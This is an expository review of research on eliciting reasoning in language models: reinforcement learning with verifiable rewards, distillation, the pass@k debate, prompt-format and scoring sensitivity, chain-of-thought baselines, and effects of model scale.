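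### Rewarding answers that beat the group

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning first. They called the result R1-Zero. For each question, the training works like this:

1. The current model writes 16 responses. The prompt asks it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.
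2. A program gives each response a reward for a correct answer and for using the tags. For code, a correct answer is one that passes a set of tests.
3. Each response gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the average of the group.
4. The training adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

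If r₁, …, r_G are the rewards of the G responses in a group, the advantage of response i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 responses to the library problem end in 47 and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. (This ignores the reward for the tags.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so the rarer a success is, the harder the training pushes the model toward it. But if all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

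The full objective also limits how much a single update can change a response's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference model, much as InstructGPT's does. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from where it started.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a vote among 16 responses raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

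R1-Zero, however, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and it met all the constraints in only 46.6% of IFEval's prompts. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, by fine-tuning on thousands of readable, conversational examples of reasoning and then adding further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The first stage left the AIME score at 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's, but later stages brought it back up. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and 83.3% on IFEval, so it improved on R1-Zero mostly in following instructions.

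### A thousand examples from a stronger model

A model can also learn to write long chains of thought by imitation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions, each with reasoning written by a Gemini model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. It raised the model's score from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and from 84.0% to 92.6% on 500 problems from MATH.

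A language model grader marked only 53.6% of the examples as correct, which suggests that the model was learning how to approach problems more than particular solutions. Training on a thousand questions picked at random gave much worse results on the AIME than training on the chosen thousand, and using all 59,000 questions in the original collection gave no substantial improvement.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer, called budget forcing. When the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their program replaced the marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the "Wait" and got three. With budget forcing, the model scored 56.7% on AIME, solving two more problems than without it. Using it too many times in a row sent the model into loops.

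*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. This is plausible for the same reason as with LIMA, since a thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. But the examples came from a stronger model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from later training. Another model, trained on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, reached 72.6% on the same AIME, so a thousand examples may have left some ability unused or untaught.

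### What a base model can solve in many tries

If reinforcement learning only exposes abilities that a model already has, the base model should solve the same problems now and then, given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. They sample n responses to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

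C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n responses, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct response. If 2 of 10 responses are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k when k is large. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. The base model's pass@1 is 5% and the trained model's is 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, but the trained model will still solve only one.

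Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This held for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

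Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the responses the trained model wrote, though they tested this on only two AIME problems. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses beat its base model at every k. Imitating a stronger model can therefore extend what a model can do, which is another reason for caution about s1.

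Muennighoff and colleagues don't address why a model would lose solutions it once had, but *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the loss to groups with no correct response. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no success, and the model learns nothing from such a group. Updates from easier problems also make the model more likely to use its usual approaches, so the rare correct solution may vanish before training ever rewards it. Zhou tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter model. On problems where the base model got none of eight responses right, training only kept the model close to the base model. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary training.

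### Lucky answers and problems nobody had solved

The main objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that pass@k counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a response as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

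They also show mathematically why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time. Responses with sound reasoning then have a positive advantage on average, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody checks it.

How much this matters depends on how common lucky answers are. Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, and it may have made mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base model's reasoning by hand. For 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, they found at least one response with valid reasoning. On the AIME they had only six clear cases, and found such a response in five. They also saw the base models overtake the trained ones in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every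 test by luck. So lucky answers probably explain part of the result on competition mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability. The researchers adapted a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were no successes to reward.

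The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. After this improved the model slightly, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its score rose sharply to nearly 100%. The skill had never appeared in 12,800 attempts, so it is hard to say the model already had it. But the partial credit had helped the model learn which programs were nearly right, so rewarding complete solutions doesn't fully explain the result. In related tests on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks but did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

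### How rare a success can be

Newer experiments suggest that the two sides are mostly describing different training conditions. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models from scratch on a game in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. This let them control exactly how often a model had seen the switch before reinforcement learning began. A model's chance of learning to switch depended on the expected number of groups containing a successful switch. The chance was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and about 90% with 80.

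With four to eight times the usual amount of training, models in 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned with the usual amount. This was almost exactly the number predicted from the count. A developer could therefore easily mistake a rare ability for a missing one. Models that learned the switch also applied it broadly, including to one tool they had never tried as a replacement during training.

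Much of the improvement from short training runs may come from learning to present answers in the required format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a required answer format. Short training raised the score from 5.0% to 17.5% when the format was required, but changed it much less when it was not. Much longer training also raised the share of correct answers in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, when it always chose the most probable token, could solve only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so it evidently already had the ability but used it unreliably.

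Reinforcement learning can achieve more with a small amount of outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models on the AIME and MATH. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When each round of training began with a teacher model's worked solutions to just 20 problems at or beyond the edge of the trained model's ability, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. The comparison suggests that the gain came from the teacher's solutions, although the paper's title credits reinforcement learning.

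*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result in a more controlled setting. Models that had been fine-tuned to reason only forward from the givens, or only backward from the goal, improved with reinforcement learning and then leveled off. A model that had learned both strategies improved further, because reinforcement learning taught it which one to use. None of the models learned a strategy during reinforcement learning that the earlier fine-tuning had left out.

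The evidence from agents, which take many steps using tools, is less clear. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and found that 37.2% of the prompts it had failed in all 16 attempts before training became at least partly solvable. The paper presents this as direct evidence of new capability. But a model that can solve a problem 2% of the time will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time, so many of these prompts may have been solvable before training.

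*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that whether training creates an ability depends less on whether it uses reinforcement learning than on whether something, such as search, interaction or new information, changes the responses the model can produce. This fits most of the results. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does successfully, so it needs some first successes to build on. These came from partial credit in Sun and colleagues' puzzles and from a teacher in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Most of the published tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters, but a developer with far more computation can find much rarer successes.

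For someone measuring a model, the dispute matters most when there is a reliable way to check answers. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts can be useful to someone who can run a program's tests, but it is almost useless to someone who can't tell which answer is right. For the second user, the rise in pass@1 is a real gain in what the model can do, wherever it came from.

### What a prompt still adds

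Chain-of-thought prompting began with worked demonstrations, but capable models probably no longer need them for mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without demonstrations on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

The demonstrations at first raised scores on GSM8K a great deal, mainly by teaching the models to put the answer where common evaluation programs read it. These programs took the last number in the response as the answer, and without demonstrations that often wasn't the number in the box. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, the scores without demonstrations became the highest. Kojima and colleagues' second prompt had avoided this kind of error in 2022.

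With the corrected scoring, the researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations. Adding demonstrations usually left the scores of strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones, about the same or lower. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen model made better demonstrations than the standard ones, but rarely beat the instruction alone. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so it was probably learning little from their content.

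Demonstrations did clearly raise the accuracy of weaker models, even after the correction. These were the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, and the small LLaMA3.2-1B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned such reasoning from the many worked solutions in their training data. This would also explain why demonstrations helped so much in 2022.

Prompts can change which problems a model solves even when its average accuracy stays the same. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy with and without eight demonstrations, but it missed 92 problems only without the demonstrations, 91 only with them, and 91 both times. It therefore solved about half the problems it missed with one prompt when given the other. Trying both prompts is a bit like giving the model two attempts, and a tester who wants to know what it can solve would learn more from both sets of answers than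 from either average.

Demonstrations can even make reasoning models perform worse. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompting consistently made R1 worse, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, with no demonstrations. But more worked solutions helped Qwen3-14B in Chung and colleagues' tests, and demonstrations may still help with other tasks, such as sorting messages by a bank's private rules.

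How much a model reasons now often depends more on a setting than on the wording of the prompt. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes the settings for 14 reasoning models. GPT-5 and o4-mini had low, medium and high effort, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. The paper concludes that test-time scaling is not yet effective for knowledge-intensive tasks, which matches the small gains from chain of thought on questions that mostly require knowledge. On other tasks, the setting can matter as much as a prompt once did. In ComplexIF, high effort nearly doubled GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate, so a score for such a model is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the effort setting.

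## How prompt format, comparison and scoring change the result

Testers make many choices that can change a model's score without changing its weights. Besides the effort setting, they choose the order of the demonstrations, the layout of the prompt, the comparison condition and the rule for extracting the answer. Each of these can move a result by tens of points, although some of the largest swings come from the scoring program rather than the model.

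### Order and layout in early models

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2, a task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. They took ten sets of four demonstrations and tried every order of each set. Reordering the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

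They traced the instability to three biases:

- The model prefers labels that appear often in the prompt.
- It prefers labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.
- It prefers words that are common in its training text. On a test with equal numbers of articles on 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

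These biases mostly push all the answers in the same direction, so a model with a poor score may still be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One prompt made GPT-3 call too many reviews positive. Raising the probability required for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%.

Finding that threshold takes labeled examples, but a tester can estimate the bias without any by putting "N/A" in place of the review. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 0.5. With one pair of demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "positive" 0.618. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by dividing:

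score(label) = p(label | review) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a review 0.55 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative", and the baseline probabilities of those answers are 0.618 and 0.382. Dividing by the baselines gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the corrected answer is "negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. Brown and colleagues had divided by an answer's probability after the word "Answer:" alone. The newer method keeps the demonstrations in the prompt when it measures the baseline, so it also corrects for the bias caused by their order.

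Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They varied things like capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after "Answer" and the numbering of options. For formats p₁, …, pₙ with the same meaning, they define:

spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ)

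With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The spread persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. Testing another format can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a reported spread means little without the number of formats tested.

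Prompt format can also change which model scores higher. When either the 13-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model led by at least 2 points under one format, switching formats put the other ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. These tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not of format. Using the same prompt for both models doesn't solve this, because a format may suit one model better than the other.

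Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions also changed the models' scores and ranking.

### When the scorer causes the swing

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. When the model wrote out an answer and a language model judged it, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the same templates. The change in scoring also made the ranking of four open-weight models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92,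 where 1 means identical rankings.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. On multiple-choice questions, though, their two scoring methods differ in more than strictness, because one compares the probabilities of fixed options and the other uses a judge to score what the model writes. MATH allows a cleaner comparison because both methods score written answers. On that benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable across prompts as the judge's.

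A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions, as in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Human raters checked the answers one model gave to 50 graduate-level science questions under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect on only 52% of the questions. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%.

A bad scoring rule can make a useful method look harmful. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found such an error in their own tests. Five small models averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge with ordinary prompts and 14.2% when the prompt asked them to think step by step. The scoring program accepted an answer only if the response or its last line began with the right letter, but the models began with words like "Let" or "First" and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence. Searching the same responses for phrases like "the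 correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%. Having each model add a single letter after its reasoning raised it to 80.8%, about the same as with ordinary prompts.

### How steady newer models are

Reordering demonstrations usually matters less now than in the most extreme GPT-3 results. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when they reordered a set and 2.3 when they replaced it. For GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model, reordering gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2 points puts about 8 points between the best and worst of 24 orders. That is much less than the 39 points in Zhao and colleagues' example, though theirs was a striking case and this is an average.

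Order may matter more when the demonstrations contain worked solutions. Chung and colleagues found that as more of these demonstrations were added, their order had a greater effect on accuracy in reasoning tasks but still had little effect in classification tasks.

Small models can still be very sensitive to where the instruction is placed. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved it away from the text to be classified, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five models on both SST-2 and a news-sorting test. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% at sorting news into four topics, where guessing gets 25%. The same change made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks. Among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, size did not reliably predict which were steadier.

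Changing the prompt can make very little difference to the best models' scores on familiar kinds of exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models got 97 to 99% of questions from the US law school admission test right whether they had no special prompt, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. Scores this high left little room for improvement, but the changes in prompt could still have lowered them and did not.

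On other tasks, even strong models' scores can depend heavily on the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on five legal classification tasks with a standard few-shot prompt, and it scored between 36.4% and 66.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. A simpler prompt without demonstrations raised GPT-5.4's score to 92.9% on one of the tasks where it had scored low. From the few-shot results alone, a reader could easily have concluded that GPT-5.4 was bad at reading contracts.

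Open-ended tasks may be even more sensitive to prompt wording. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent creatures from other planets and receive a score for novelty. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra under the original wording, 4.26 to 3.07, but Astra scored higher under two of five rewordings. Each of these rewordings had only ten responses per model, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

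### Direct answers that contain reasoning

The gain from chain of thought is a model's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy when it answers directly. If the model also reasons in its supposedly direct answers, the measured gain will be too small.

Models often write out their reasoning even with their reasoning mode off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found visible reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses to GSM8K and MATH problems with the mode off. Telling six models to answer "directly without any reasoning" reduced the share of responses with visible reasoning from 99.7% to 62.0% on these benchmarks. Accuracy also fell by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely. On yes-or-no questions, the same instruction removed nearly all visible reasoning and hardly changed accuracy.

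Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined what this does to measured gains in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer. They had each model answer every question in three ways:

- For chain of thought, the prompt asks the model to think step by step.
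- For the requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working.
- For the forced baseline, the tester uses the same request but also writes the opening of an answer box into the model's reply, then stops the model after at most 16 tokens.

On the library problem, a model might answer the request with "5 × 14 = 70 and 70 − 23 = 47, so 47 books are left." In the forced baseline, its reply starts inside the answer box, so it has almost no room to write the multiplication first.

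The main tests covered 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, on GSM8K, 398 MATH problems with numerical answers, and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers averaged each model's gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, some of them repeats, so that a single odd wording couldn't determine the result. They held out a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to check the findings afterwards. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

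The share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens, w, averaged 43% on GSM8K and MATH and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Short answers almost never contained a reasoning step, while about two thirds of long answers on GSM8K and MATH did, and 44% of those on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question.

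The long answers were also more accurate. On the MATH questions where models gave a long requested answer, they got 38.0% right. On the same questions, they got 17.7% right when forced to answer immediately and 46.9% with a chain of thought.

The most accurate model tested on mathematics was Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH, chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 over the forced one. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen4-Max still gave long answers to 79% of the questions, and every long answer in a sample contained a reasoning step. The smaller gain alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the model hardly needs written reasoning.

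Changing the baseline also changed which of two models gained more in 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the template reversed 4 to 8% of pairs. Some reversals involved very small differences, but changing the baseline also reversed 50 of the 314 MATH pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Among six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, it reversed 9 of 45 comparisons.

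### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline and R its accuracy in the requested one. Suppose long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then:

R = wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting both sides from C gives the correction:

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

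For Qwen4-Max, this predicts a gain over the requested baseline of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

Under the same formula, the choice of baseline can reverse which of two models gains more. Suppose model A scores 90% with a chain of thought and 40% when forced to answer, and model B scores 80% and 50%. A gains 50 points over the forced baseline and B gains 30. If A gives long answers to 80% of requests and B to none, A's gain over the requested baseline is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, while B's is still 30.

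For each measure, the table counts the pairs of models that the measure ranks in a different order than the measured gain over the requested baseline does. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the required format, while content scoring also accepts correct answers in other formats.

| Benchmark and scoring | Pairs | Different order with forced gain | Different order with corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
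| GSM8K, strict | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| MATH, strict | 406 | 84 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, content | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, content | 406 | 84 | 88 |

The correction works best on MATH. On GSM8K, many answers just over 16 tokens contain no reasoning, so w is too high. Setting the threshold for a long answer at 32 tokens would have reduced the 48 pairs to 21.

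It fails on BIG-Bench Hard with strict scoring because many answers requested to be short left out the required box and were marked wrong, which made the baselines differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. On HotpotQA, answers are often long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. Chain of thought also added very little there, so small differences were enough to change the order.

The forced baseline can also change a model's answers in ways that w doesn't capture. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of the MATH requests, so the formula predicts almost the same accuracy in both baselines. But with content scoring, the model got 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the tester began its reply. Starting the reply can also lower accuracy. When Lei and colleagues did this on GSM8K and MATH and let the models keep writing, the average accuracy of four models fell from 83.8%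 to 32.8%, counting only the first boxed answer.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its model for short answers should measure the gain over that request. A researcher who wants to know what a model can do without writing its steps needs something closer to the forced baseline, though a forced score may still understate that ability. Ariel and colleagues found that rewording the request reversed 13% of GSM8K pairs under the requested baseline, compared with 1% under the forced baseline. Even after the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long.

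### Conclusions that depend on the baseline

The choice of baseline can determine whether a method seems to help or hurt. On GSM8K, adding five demonstrations with direct answers lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points in the forced one. The demonstrations cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, they evidently stopped many models from reasoning, which lowered accuracy more than the examples raised it. In the forced baseline, the models already wrote almost no reasoning, so the demonstrations could not reduce it much.

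On BIG-Bench Hard, scoring made the larger difference. The same kind of prompt raised accuracy in the requested baseline by 21.72 points with strict scoring but only 1.42 points with content scoring, because the demonstrations had mostly taught the models to put their answers in the box.

Ariel and colleagues also tested Kojima and colleagues' claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought. They used eight series of models, each made up of different-sized models from one developer and generation. Switching from the requested baseline to the forced one reduced the number of series for which the claim held from seven to four on MATH and from four to three on GSM8K, but increased it from six to eight on BIG-Bench Hard.

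Models can also be compared by accuracy instead of size. On MATH, when one model's direct answers were 10 points more accurate than another's, its gain from chain of thought was about 0.3 points larger against the requested baseline and 10.7 points larger against the forced baseline. This is probably because the requested answers already contain reasoning, which hides much of the stronger models' gain.

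Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps most on symbolic tasks, and this held with both baselines. On BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought raised scores on symbolic tasks by 14.5 points more than on language tasks with the requested baseline, and by 18.2 points more with the forced one.

Using the wrong baseline can lead a team to pick the wrong models for chain of thought. Suppose a team can use chain of thought with only a third of its models and will ask the others for short answers. If it chose that third by gains over the forced baseline on MATH, it would lose 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best possible choice. Multiplying each gain by 1 − w reduced the loss to 0.8 points. Estimating w doesn't require an answer key, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it well on the mathematics benchmarks.

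### What a report needs to state

Other people can interpret a prompted score only if the report gives these details:

- **The prompts.** The report should print the full text, including the position of the instruction and the demonstrations in order. It should also give the system's reasoning and sampling settings.
- **The number of templates.** It should say how the tester chose them and what they varied. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that sensitivity depends on the model, the dataset and the kind of change, so ten versions that differ only in punctuation are a weak test.
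- **The comparison condition.** For a chain-of-thought gain, this means saying whether the tester requested or forced the direct answer, and what share of the direct answers were long.
- **The rule for extracting answers.** Karmakar and Chatterjee also recommend keeping the full responses, so that others can score them again if the rule turns out to be wrong.
- **The spread.** An average should come with the lowest and highest scores or a standard deviation across templates, along with the number of questions.

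Testers should also state whether their main figure is an average or the best result. A tester who wants the best prompt should choose it on one set of questions and report its score on another, because choosing on the test questions inflates the result. If chance alone makes scores vary by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 24 equally good prompts will score about 4 points above their average. In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 250 questions were enough to find a nearly optimal order of demonstrations, but the best order for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH.

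## How the three methods depend on model scale

In early experiments, all three methods helped large models much more than small ones, and some small models did worse with them than without them. Many people concluded that chain-of-thought prompting needs a model with about 100 billion parameters. Models less than a tenth of that size now benefit greatly from it, so parameter count was only part of the reason for the early failures.

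### The first results, size by size

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with size, and few-shot scores rose faster. On LAMBADA, a fill-in-the-blank prompt helped the largest model but hurt the smallest. Some tasks were nearly impossible for all but the largest model. Accuracy on three-digit addition, for example, was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*).

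In the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues tried instruction tuning on five sizes of the same base model. They trained each one on about 40 tasks, then tested it on inference, factual questions and common sense, which were left out of training. The models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters improved substantially, but those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion did worse than before the training. Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that learning 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

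Chain-of-thought prompting had a similar pattern. The table shows accuracy with direct answers and with a chain of thought in the experiments by Wei and colleagues that introduced the method. (The sizes of the GPT models are the researchers' assumptions.)

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 → 1.6 | 5.2 → 2.4 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 → 8.2 | 8.7 → 32.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 → 14.3 | 7.6 → 44.9 |
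| GPT 6.7B | 4.0 → 2.4 | 4.5 → 2.8 |
| GPT 175B | 15.6 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 → 4.1 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 → 29.9 | 7.3 → 73.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 | 42.2 → 94.7 |

On GSM8K, all seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost accuracy, including four that are not in the table. The losses were only 0.8 to 2.2 points, but these models scored under 5% to begin with, so their scores could not fall far. On SingleOp, which consists of one-step problems, GPT 6.7B fell from 13.5% to 3.9%.

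Chain-of-thought prompting can help models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, although Wei and colleagues wrote, in an often-quoted claim, that it brings gains only at around that size. In their own results, it tripled PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K and raised its score on MultiArith from 7.3% to 73.7%. PaLM 8B gained 11.6 points on MultiArith and 20.1 on judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. The researchers also wrote that joining the last letters of names requires 100 billion parameters, yet PaLM 62B got about 85% of two-word names right with a chain of thought, compared with 6.8% without one.

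The experiments couldn't have located a threshold precisely, because the GPT models jump from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion, and neither LaMDA nor PaLM has a size between 8 billion and 60 billion.

### What went wrong in small models

Some small models scored far below chance with chain-of-thought prompting. The smallest GPT model, with 350 million parameters, scored 0.9% on StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have failed to give a readable answer almost every time. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. Scores this low show that the prompt didn't work, but very little about what the models knew.

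Arithmetic errors also hid some correct reasoning. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, scored 16.6% on a set of fairly easy math word problems when it answered directly and 19.1% with a chain of thought. When a program redid the calculations in the same chains, the score rose to 42.7%. UL2 had evidently set up many problems correctly and then miscalculated, so the 2.5-point gain greatly understates how much of its reasoning was correct.

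To see what a larger model does better, the researchers read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions and sorted the errors:

- 20 were failures to understand the problem.
- 18 left out one step.
- 7 were of other kinds, such as invented facts or repetition.

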